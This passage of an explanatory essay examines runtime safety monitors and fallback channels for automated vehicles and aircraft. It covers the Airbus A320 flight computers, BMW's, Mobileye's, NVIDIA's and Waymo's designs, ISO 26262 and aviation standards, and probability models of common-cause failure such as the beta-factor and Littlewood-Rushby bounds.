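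This test is weaker than the one in Simplex because it simulates the proposed command without checking that the fallback controller could still keep the car safe afterwards. A command could pass every check during the simulated period yet leave the car too close to an obstacle to stop one step later, unless the distance and time limits are generous enough. Each added criterion is also another reason to overrule a command that would not have hurt anyone. A restricted area may justify an intervention, but slowing down on a motorway to stay within a fuel budget could make a safe situation dangerous.

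In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles that use *foundation models*, large general-purpose networks that can interpret images and language. They put a Simplex-style backstop around the learned controller and focus mostly on the information that reaches it. They propose that a perception network that reports "pedestrian" should also report how certain it is and under what conditions its judgement holds, and should be able to return "unknown" when those conditions fail.

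That would keep the monitor from treating a guess as a fact, but it still needs a rule for "unknown" objects. If it treats them all as obstacles, the car will brake for plastic bags, but if it treats them as empty road, the car will sometimes hit a real obstacle.

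## How cars and aircraft arrange their channels, and what safety standards require

A monitor can check a command by computing it a second time and comparing the results, or by testing it against a simpler rule, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. Airliner flight controls rely heavily on comparison, because two computers that are working correctly should arrive at almost the same answer. Two good driving systems may choose different paths through the same traffic, so carmakers depend more on simple rules.

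### Paired computers on the Airbus A320

On the A320, electrical signals connect the pilot's sidestick to the control surfaces. Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) handle most of the flight control. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates how far to move a control surface, and a monitoring channel, which repeats the calculation on its own processor with its own program. If the results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects. Airbus engineers Dominique Brière and Pascal Traverse described this design in a 1993 paper.

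When a flight control computer on an Airbus A320 fails, it only has to stop sending commands. It doesn't have to work out which of its channels was wrong, because another computer can take over. Elevator aileron computer (ELAC) 2 normally moves the elevators. If it disconnects, ELAC 1 replaces it, and if both ELACs are lost, a spoiler elevator computer (SEC) takes over. If all the computers fail, the pilots still have mechanical control of the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser.

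Airbus also tried to prevent one programming mistake from disabling all the flight control computers. The ELACs and SECs use different processors, and the command and monitoring programs differ within each type, which makes four programs. But the computers share sources of speed and attitude data, and all four programs could contain the same mistaken requirement for how the aircraft should respond, so the channels could still produce the same wrong output.

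The comparison also needs a tolerance loose enough that small timing differences don't disconnect working computers, but tight enough that a faulty computer disconnects before its bad command reaches the control surfaces. Airbus suspected corrupted data in an ELAC after a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command in October 2025.

### Throttle monitoring in cars

Carmakers faced a smaller version of this problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with software. A group of German manufacturers agreed on a common three-level design, the *E-Gas monitoring concept*. Level 1 controls the engine. Level 2 calculates how much torque the driver could reasonably be asking for and compares it with an estimate of what the engine is producing. Level 3 tests the processor, partly through a separate chip that sends it test questions and checks that the answers are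 correct and on time.

The pedal has two position sensors, but Levels 1 and 2 run on the same processor. A processor fault could corrupt both the engine control and its monitor, so Level 3 needs separate hardware. When a check finds a serious enough fault, the system cuts power to the throttle motor and a spring moves the throttle to a nearly closed position. The car loses most of its power but keeps its steering and brakes, so the design needs no second engine controller.

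### Adding a fallback

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the primary controller the *doer* and its monitor the *checker*. Engineers build the checker to a higher standard, and it shuts the doer down when the doer behaves dangerously. Shutting down the controller is enough for a throttle, but *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a self-driving car can't always stop. The *doer/checker/fallback* design therefore adds a backup controller that can bring the car to a safer place.

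Törngren and colleagues require the car to end its journey safely when its supervisor fails, even if the main driving system is working, because the car would otherwise continue without protection. This rule reduces availability, since each added part that can break is another possible cause of a stop.

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar four-part design proposed by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. A primary system and a fallback both produce driving commands in every cycle, and a monitor checks both. A decision system forwards the primary's command if the monitor approves it and otherwise forwards the fallback's. The primary, the monitor and the fallback may each fail in any way, including by sending nonsense.

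The decision system consists of two units that can fail only in limited ways, for example because each has processors that execute the same instructions in step and stop when their results differ. This is one answer to Downer's question of who manages the redundancy management, which is to end the chain of managing components at one simple enough that designers can restrict how it fails.

TTTech Auto, which sells such architectures, says it checked every failure scenario in a model of the design and found it safe. It gives a target of about one failure per 100 million hours for cars in which passengers can sleep. Such a model can show that no broken part makes the whole system fail, but not how often the primary and the monitor will both miss the same pedestrian.

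### Mobileye's guardian

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, calls its version *Primary-Guardian-Fallback*. The guardian checks whether the primary's output is acceptable, and if it isn't, the car uses the fallback's output instead. This works for outputs such as the position of a lane, where three systems would rarely give exactly the same number, so a simple majority vote would fail.

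Any one of the primary, the guardian and the fallback can be wrong without harm. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the car uses the fallback, which is right. If only the guardian is wrong, the car uses either the primary or the fallback, and both are right. If only the fallback is wrong, the car never uses it. Two errors can defeat the design. For example, if the guardian rejects a correct primary and the fallback is wrong, the car makes a mistake that the primary alone would not have made.

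Mobileye also separates its sensors. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one subsystem uses only cameras and another only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, and Mobileye has built development cars that drive using either subsystem alone. Mobileye claims that validating each subsystem separately reduces the data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

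The claim uses the multiplication rule, so it depends on the two subsystems failing independently. Independence is more plausible with different sensors than with two cameras, but heavy rain can degrade both subsystems. The two complete models can also conflict, as when the cameras detect an obstacle and the radar and lidar don't. Braking when either subsystem detects an obstacle produces more false interventions, while braking only when both do produces more missed ones.

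In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) want a self-driving system to go at least as long between failures, on average, as human drivers do. They don't consider a good average sufficient, so they also want the system to eliminate unreasonable risks. The manufacturer has to define openly which risks are unreasonable.

### BMW's three safety channels

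BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drove the 7 Series in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It was a *Level 3* system, which means the driver could look away but had to take over on request. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road all the time and is in effect the backup.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's description of the design, since Werling works for BMW. A *comfort channel* combines data from all the sensors and normally drives the car. Three safety channels, one each for cameras, radar and lidar, check constraints such as a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. If the car violates constraints computed from at least two of these channels, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. The paper's worked examples use a simplified version in which the car brakes hard instead.

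With this two-out-of-three vote, a single faulty sensor can neither cause nor prevent an emergency stop. If the radar reports a metal sign as a stopped car, the cameras and lidar outvote it. However, a real obstacle that only the lidar detects will not trigger the backstop.

In the simplified design, the channels share an estimate of the lane's position, which combines camera data with a map and satellite positioning. If that estimate is wrong, all three channels may place a real obstacle outside the car's lane. They also share the speed measurement, the brakes and the *arbiter*, which switches away from the comfort channel.

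Werling and colleagues use an example with illustrative numbers to explain why BMW wanted the three channels. A car has stopped halfway into the lane, and the vehicle in front steers around it. Suppose this happens once every 50 hours of driving, and a collision causes severe injury one time in ten. To keep such injuries below one per billion hours, the system may fail at most once in two million encounters. Demonstrating this for the whole system would take about two million successful trials. If the channels rarely fail together, each one can be much less reliable than that and so needs much less testing.

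An earlier BMW system duplicated more of the machinery. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) studied this design, which was already in road testing and had a main channel and a fallback channel that could each drive the car. The car had two sets of sensors, brakes and power steering but only one drive unit, because losing propulsion is safe. Small programs on the control units decided together which channel was in charge. If one unit stopped sending signals, the others treated it as failed.

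The switch had to take at most 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Schmid and colleagues used *model checking*, in which software explores the possible sequences of events in a model, and found failures that they say other analyses would have missed. Their finding supports Downer's observation that managing redundancy becomes complicated. It also shows that engineers can find some of the resulting faults before the car reaches customers.

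BMW confirmed in March 2026 that it no longer sells its Level 3 system, saying demand was too low to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The option cost €5,110 in Germany and did not work in roadworks, rain or wintry conditions below 3°C. The Level 2 system that replaces it costs €1,450 on the iX3. According to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, validation and lidar added to the cost of Level 3, and Mercedes was also dropping its Level 3 system from the S-Class. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November 2026 that BMW was still developing the technology but not offering it on the updated 7 Series.

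The withdrawal means that one of the best-documented designs for a production car will provide less road experience than its engineers could have hoped for, but it isn't evidence that the backstop was unsafe.

### How NVIDIA and Waymo check learned models

In its product brief for Halos, a safety system for autonomous vehicles, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) describes running an end-to-end learned model beside a conventional stack, which has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. The learned model proposes a plan, safety guardrails check it, and the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a version of this pairing for driver assistance, according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*.

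In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as rule-based functions with defined limits, including automatic emergency braking. Its more recent *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". This is a claim about design, and NVIDIA gives no figure for how often the checks fail on the same inputs as the model.

The fallback's task depends on the car's level of automation. At Level 2, NVIDIA requires the system to detect a failure and return control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, the system must keep driving after a failure until it reaches a *minimal-risk condition*, such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

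Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a large learned model to generate the car's path. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that a separate onboard layer verifies each path, but the foundation model that generates paths also generates signals for validating them. Waymo uses it to train smaller models with a similar structure, which run in the car. If the onboard check depends on those signals, the design is open to the common-cause failure that Wang and colleagues warn about. Combining cameras, lidar and radar makes the model less likely to miss an object but doesn't make the check independent.

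Waymo gives little detail about what the car does when the layer rejects a path. In 2018, Törngren and colleagues noticed a similar gap in safety reports from Waymo and General Motors, which described duplicated systems but explained little about how to resolve disagreements between them. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents the newer disclosure as an attempt to win trust after incidents in which pets died.

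Waymo says it wants a check because purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai gave this reason in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has more experience of driverless operation than most of its rivals, so its view deserves some weight, but as Axios points out, it also benefits commercially if regulators demand what it already has.

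Outsiders have examined parts of both companies' work.

| Assessor | What it examined |
|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | NVIDIA's development process and its DriveOS 6.0 operating system, against the car industry's functional safety standard |
| TÜV Rheinland | NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems |
| Euro NCAP | The whole Mercedes-Benz CLA, including emergency braking and lane-keeping |
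| TÜV SÜD | Waymo's programmes for building its safety case and for remote assistance |

Both companies publicise these results, and Waymo (2025) calls its audits the first of their kind. EVMagz reports that the Waymo review used an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and an international standard for assurance arguments. Such reviews can find a badly run process or an operating system that lets one program corrupt another. They don't establish how many dangerous plans a backstop lets through or how many good ones it rejects, which are the two numbers that matter most for a backstop. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory has outside accreditation, but it inspects NVIDIA's own platform.

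### The aviation rule against single failures

For large aircraft, European and American rules require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one. The European certification specification, CS-25.1309, has long included both conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added the single-failure condition explicitly to its equivalent rule in 2024. Before then, it relied on guidance and other rules to achieve much of the same effect.

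Under the second condition, an engineer can't justify leaving a critical valve without a backup by calculating that it fails only once in ten billion hours. The condition also applies to the backstop. If a monitor relies on a single sensor and can force the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive when that sensor fails, the design violates the condition, however reliable the sensor is.

Two channels satisfy the rule only if no single event disables both. Engineers therefore look for shared power supplies, wires that pass through the same part of the fuselage, and outside events such as a burst tyre or a bird strike. They also look for shared design mistakes, which are harder to find.

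Aviation regulators accept somewhat less rigorous development when two channels are developed independently. A function whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs the highest development level, A. Under the guideline ARP4754, two sufficiently independent functions can instead both meet Level B, or one can meet Level A and the other a level as low as C.

Engineers get less credit for writing a second, dissimilar program to do the same job. Törngren and colleagues note that DO-178B, an aviation software guideline, discourages engineers from relying mainly on this method because its effect is hard to quantify. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, kept this caution. Airbus can use dissimilar programs as extra protection, but it still has to verify each one.

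### Splitting a requirement between two channels in a car

The car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, rates hazards by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The rating determines an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Requirements below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

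*Decomposition* lets engineers divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop one or both to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. The last split suits a complicated doer, developed at QM, with a simple checker at D. Decomposition does not relax the limits on random hardware failures.

To claim that two elements are independent, engineers have to carry out a *dependent-failure analysis*. It covers common causes, such as a shared power supply, and *cascading failures*, in which a fault in one element spreads to the other, for example when one program overwrites the other's memory. The analysis is largely qualitative, so it can help engineers find and remove connections between the elements, but it doesn't measure the probability that both fail together.

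Werling and colleagues show how this works for a Level 2 lane-keeping system. The driver could not correct a sudden extreme turn of the wheel, so a simple limiter on steering force, which doesn't use the lane's position, has to meet ASIL D. The driver can correct gentler errors, so the complicated software that finds the lane can often be developed at QM.

At Level 3, the driver may not be watching, and this division no longer works. Voting among BMW's three safety channels protects the car from a hardware or software fault in any one of them, so Werling and colleagues thought the channels could in principle have met a lower safety integrity level. But ISO 26262 allows a reduction only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. No camera or radar detects every obstacle, so none of the channels qualified, and BMW had to develop each to the full level.

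Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard, which was written for faults that engineers can find and fix. The stricter reading has some merit, though, because a channel that sometimes misses obstacles without being broken already depends on the other channels for its safety, and less rigorous software would give it a second way to fail. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers errors by systems that are working as designed. It calls for dividing the acceptable risk among components but, in Werling and colleagues' view, is vague about how to do so. They find ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on artificial intelligence, vague on the same point.

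For the earlier BMW system, Schmid and colleagues assign ASIL D to normal driving and to the logic that switches channels, but ASIL B to driving on the fallback, because the car slows down and the risk falls. The lower level depends on the fallback being used this way, and it assumes that nothing disables both channels at once.

### Runtime assurance and machine learning in aircraft

ASTM F3269 applies the Simplex idea to aircraft. The standards body ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. It puts a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a complex function that engineers cannot fully assure by conventional means. These protective parts and the handling of the data they use must meet the level of assurance required for the hazard.

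This gives the second channel more credit than a duplicate program gets under DO-178C, because the safety argument no longer depends on the complex function working correctly. But F3269 is an industry practice, and an applicant still has to persuade the regulator that it suits the particular aircraft. The single-failure rule also still applies to the monitor and the switch.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows for this approach in its guidance on machine learning. The second version of its concept paper, issued in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA suggests monitoring a learned system's output and handing over to a conventional backup to address risks that remain because engineers cannot fully explain the system. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as a step towards formal rules.

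The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. EASA's concept paper excludes systems that keep learning in operation, so it would not cover the Neural Simplex design of Phan and colleagues, which retrains its controller while the backup has control.

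## What probability models say about two channels

Safety standards give engineers credit for independent channels, but the analysis behind that credit is mostly qualitative. Probability models make the analysis quantitative. Engineers must get the inputs from elsewhere, but the models show which inputs matter most and how much an error in one can change the result.

Suppose a camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a radar system also misses one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a one in a million chance that both miss the same obstacle. That is correct only if the radar also misses one in 1,000 of the obstacles that the camera misses. Those obstacles are more likely than obstacles in general to be small, half hidden or in heavy rain. If the radar misses one in ten of them, both systems miss one obstacle in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying. Testing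 each system separately would not show which rate is correct, because each system would miss one obstacle in 1,000 either way.

### Three sensors and 1,000 pedestrians

Werling and colleagues illustrate the appeal of multiplication with a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the first sensor misses nobody, the second misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. A sensor with a clean record could still miss the next pedestrian, so the estimate for each sensor is (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

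p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 91,000. (The last term is there because the three products each count the case in which all the sensors miss.) Engineers who tested the car as a whole would need about 100,000 successful stops, without one failure, to reach the same estimate. Knowing the design reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

The vote misses more pedestrians than braking on any single sensor's report, which would miss only about 6 in a billion on the same assumptions. But if each sensor also reports a pedestrian who isn't there on one clear stretch of road in 1,000, braking on any single report would cause false interventions on about 3 stretches in 1,000, while the vote would cause them on about 3 in a million.

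Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step, because the three sensors work on different physical principles, and they warn that the numbers are illustrative.

Even when failures are independent, a voting system can be less reliable than a single channel. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, modelled the hardware of a self-driving car whose sensors fail about once in 100,000 hours and whose processors fail about once in 10,000. The model includes no repairs. A system that needs two of its three sensors and two of its three processors is at first more reliable than one with a single sensor and a single processor, but it becomes less reliable over the average service life.

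The reason is easy to work out for the processors alone. A single processor lasts 10,000 hours on average. With three running, the first fails after 3,333 hours on average, and the second fails 5,000 hours later, stopping the system after a total of 8,333. Voting protects a short trip very well, but over years without repair, the extra processors are mostly more parts that can break. A system with four processors that needs only two lasts 10,833 hours on average. Julitz and colleagues think carmakers should consider that arrangement more often, although two processors could then disagree with the other two and leave no majority.

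### How quickly a shared cause dominates

The simplest way to allow for common causes is the *beta-factor model*, which reliability engineers have used since the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables every channel, and that the rest are independent. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each channel fails one-tenth as often, the probability that both fail independently falls by a factor of 100, but the probability that a shared cause disables both falls only by a factor of ten. Shared causes therefore account for a larger share of the remaining failures as the channels improve.

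The table gives the expected number of missed pedestrians per 100,000 encounters for a car like the one in the BMW example, with the same two-out-of-three vote, if each of the three sensors misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Missed through the common cause | Missed through independent failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
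| 5% | 10 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.0 | 21.0 |

Even when only 1 per cent of a channel's failures have a common cause, those failures produce more joint failures than independent failures do. Engineers could not tell from the 1,000 test encounters which row is right, because even at 10 per cent the expected number of joint failures is only 0.2, and about four out of five such tests would have none. To confirm the top row directly, they would need roughly the 100,000 encounters they were hoping to avoid.

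Engineers can learn more from quantities that vary in every encounter, such as the distance at which each sensor first detects an obstacle. Werling and colleagues advise modelling any condition that affects several sensors at once, even if its effect on each is weak, because it might still raise the overall risk. Dependence can also extend beyond the sensors. Rain, for example, shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so the car detects obstacles later when it needs more room to stop. A model that treats these two effects as unrelated could underestimate the risk.

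Such conditions are easy to overlook. Werling and colleagues compare two test plans on simulated data in which the angle of an obstacle affects detection only at higher speeds. A plan of 100 experiments that changed one factor at a time did not reveal the angle's effect, but a plan of 96 that covered every combination of the four factors did. Neither plan could have revealed the effect of a factor that was not on the engineers' list.

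With identical copies, β for design faults is close to 1. The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, took off on 4 June 1996 with two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly. When a number related to that speed grew too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, the standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The second unit would have helped with a random hardware fault in the first, the kind of failure the designers had in mind.

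### Situations that are hard for every channel

Two teams that write separate programs are less likely to make exactly the same mistake. But Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such programs generally don't fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

They gave each situation x a difficulty θ(x). This is the probability that a program fails in that situation if it is chosen at random from all the programs that competent teams might write. In a given situation, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the situations that the system encounters gives

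P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. E[θ] is the probability that a single program fails, so the first term is the usual product. The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult.

Suppose one encounter in 100 takes place in heavy spray, and a channel fails in a tenth of those encounters and in no others, so it fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 overall. If two such channels share no parts or code and fail independently of each other in spray, both fail in 1 in 100 of the encounters in spray, which is 1 in 10,000 of all encounters. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities gives 1 in a million, which is too low because the same weather makes both channels more likely to fail.

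Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the overall failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the channels fail together less often than independent channels would. Suppose spray is hard for the camera and steel bridges are hard for the radar. If no encounter involves both, the two channels in the example never fail together. If a tenth of each channel's hard encounters are also hard for the other, they fail together once in 100,000 encounters, which is ten times pA × pB.

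Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it unfair to take these models as evidence against diverse channels, as people often have, because a second channel can help even when its failures aren't independent of the first's. In the spray example, the second channel still cuts failures tenfold. The gain for a particular pair of channels is hard to show because engineers seldom know the covariance. Experiments with separately written programs confirm that failures coincide too often for independence, but an average over many programs doesn't give the covariance for one vehicle.

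### Mobileye's case for less testing

The strongest claims for multiplying failure probabilities in road vehicles come from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Demonstrating this on the road would take at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Even a billion hours without a fatality would be weak evidence, because a system that only just met the target would have about a 37 per cent chance of causing none in that time. A change to the planning software would also mean starting the test again.

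Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose governing planning with formal rules, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, and testing sensing on recorded data. They estimate that the tests need around 100,000 hours of data, because at least two independent subsystems detect each object.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable*, makes the same argument with simpler arithmetic. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. A camera subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem each run for 10,000 hours, on average, between failures that matter for safety. If they are independent, both fail only once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than his goal. (His comparison with direct testing contains a slip. He equates 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour with 30 billion miles, but the correct figure is 300 million.)

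Multiplying two hourly failure probabilities gives the chance that both subsystems fail within the same hour, but how often the failures overlap depends on how long they last. If each failure is a missed detection that lasts one second, independent failures overlap about once in 180 billion hours. If each is a dirty sensor that goes unnoticed for ten hours of driving, they overlap about once in 5 million hours, which falls short of Weast's goal of 10 million hours even though the failures have no common cause.

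The argument doesn't need exact independence. Two subsystems are *approximately independent* if they fail together at most c times as often as the product of their failure rates, for some modest c. With 100,000 hours of data, engineers might hope to show that each subsystem fails about once in 100,000 hours. The product is then one joint failure in 10 billion hours, so a target of one in a billion hours allows c to be as high as 10. This is a real margin, but in the spray example c was 100.

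The same requirement looks more demanding as a conditional probability. The radar and lidar may fail in at most one of every 10,000 camera failures. To check this directly, engineers would need about 10,000 camera failures, which would take a billion hours at one failure per 100,000 hours. Mobileye's argument therefore replaces a billion hours of driving with an assumption about how the subsystems fail. Engineers can support the assumption by testing both subsystems together in rain, glare and darkness, where failures are common enough to count. They have much less evidence for conditions that nobody has thought to test.

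### A monitor that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to avoid the covariance for a backstop whose monitor is simple enough. They started from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. Regulators instead required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably argue that it has no design faults, although a regulator would not accept that as certain.

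Littlewood and Rushby describe the simple channel by the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail dangerously. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails when needed, and let pB now be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. Then

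P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because B's imperfection does not vary from one situation to the next. Heavy spray makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot change whether B was built with a fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One contains every situation the system might encounter, and the other contains every program B's developers might have written. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

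Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and the assessors' uncertainty can bring dependence back. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes common to both channels and assume that any such mistake makes the whole system fail. The bound becomes roughly C + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessors' estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of that comes from C. British assessors commonly refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, so improving the channels soon stops lowering the figure they will accept.

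Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a bound that requires no assumption about how the assessors' beliefs are related. To apply it, assessors multiply their upper limits for pA and pB and add their doubts about the two limits. If they are 95 per cent confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

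### The risk of a monitored vehicle

A monitor in a vehicle works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby replace the probability of failure on each demand with a rate per hour. In any short interval, a missed intervention requires the primary controller to fail and the monitor to be imperfect. By the same reasoning as before, the rate is at most the primary controller's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect. False interventions come from the monitor or from parts it shares with the primary controller. Weighting both kinds of failure by their cost gives

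risk per hour ≤ c1(M1 + FA·PB1) + c2(M2 + FB2·PB2)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c1 | Cost of a missed intervention |
| c2 | Cost of a false intervention |
| FA | Rate at which the primary controller does something unsafe, leaving out the failures counted in M1 |
| PB1 | Probability that the monitor has any fault that could cause a missed intervention |
| M1 | Rate of missed interventions caused by parts that the primary controller and monitor share, such as a sensor |
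| PB2 | Probability that the monitor has any fault that could cause a false intervention |
| FB2 | Rate of false interventions if the monitor does have such a fault |
| M2 | Rate of false interventions caused by shared parts |

Suppose the primary controller does something unsafe once in 10,000 hours (FA = 10⁻⁴), the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of containing a relevant fault (PB1 = 10⁻²), and shared parts defeat both once in a million hours (M1 = 10⁻⁶). The rate of missed interventions is at most

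10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Without a monitor, the vehicle would do something unsafe about 10⁻⁴ times per hour, so the monitor cuts the rate about fiftyfold. Half of the remaining rate comes from the shared parts. If engineers spent years on verification to reduce PB1 to 10⁻⁴, the total would fall only to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and giving the monitor its own sensor could achieve the same reduction.

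False interventions can cancel the benefit. Take a monitor with a 10 per cent chance of a fault that causes false interventions (PB2 = 0.1), and suppose such a fault would trigger one every 100 hours (FB2 = 10⁻²). With M2 = 0, the expected rate is 10⁻³ per hour, ten times the rate at which the primary controller does anything unsafe. The monitor prevents about 0.98 × 10⁻⁴ unsafe events per hour, so it reduces the total risk only if

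c2 × 10⁻³ < c1 × 0.98 × 10⁻⁴

which means that a false intervention must cost less than about a tenth of a missed one.

Many cars would pass this test. If one unnecessary braking in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, and such a collision does a tenth as much harm as a missed intervention, c2 is a thousandth of c1. Weast goes further, treating false detections as a matter of comfort as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. An unnecessary intervention can do much more harm in an aircraft. On American Airlines Flight 903, a monitor blanked the pilots' displays while the aircraft was stalling.

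False interventions are easier to test for than missed ones because they show up in ordinary driving. A monitor that brakes for no reason once every 100 hours on average has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 1,000 hours of testing without doing so. To test for missed interventions, engineers have to wait for the primary controller to fail or make it fail on purpose.

The formula assumes that the vehicle is safe once the monitor has raised the alarm. To model the monitor and backup controller together, engineers also have to add the backup's failures. A backup that mishandles one emergency in 1,000 adds about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour to the failure rate in the example. If it mishandles one in ten, it adds 10⁻⁵, which is more than all the other failures combined.

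Perfection also means only that the monitor correctly checks the property its designers chose. A monitor can calculate the dry-road stopping distance without error and still act too late on a wet road. The monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified, but the specification treated a rapid roll as a sign of bad data, and the roll was real. Littlewood and Rushby argue that no such property can be perfect, because it represents the danger better in some situations than in others. Choosing a better property can matter more than removing the last fault from the monitor. After a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340, they suggested monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have given a much earlier warning than a check for low fuel.

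### Why a learned monitor gets little credit

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ is credible for a simple program that engineers have formally verified. Such a low probability is hardly credible for a learned monitor, because a single failure in testing proves that a monitor is imperfect, and networks that recognise objects nearly always make some errors. Werling and colleagues say, for example, that no current perception system can meet with certainty a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre, and that intensive testing will always turn up violations. Engineers cannot replace the tests with a proof either, because nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

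For a monitor that is known to be imperfect, PB1 is 1 and the bound on missed interventions is M1 + FA, which is no better than having no monitor. A learned monitor can still be useful, because the bound assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. One that catches 90 per cent of them would cut the rate tenfold, but to claim that reduction, engineers need to know how often the monitor fails when the primary controller has already failed. The Littlewood-Rushby method was meant to avoid the need to estimate that quantity.

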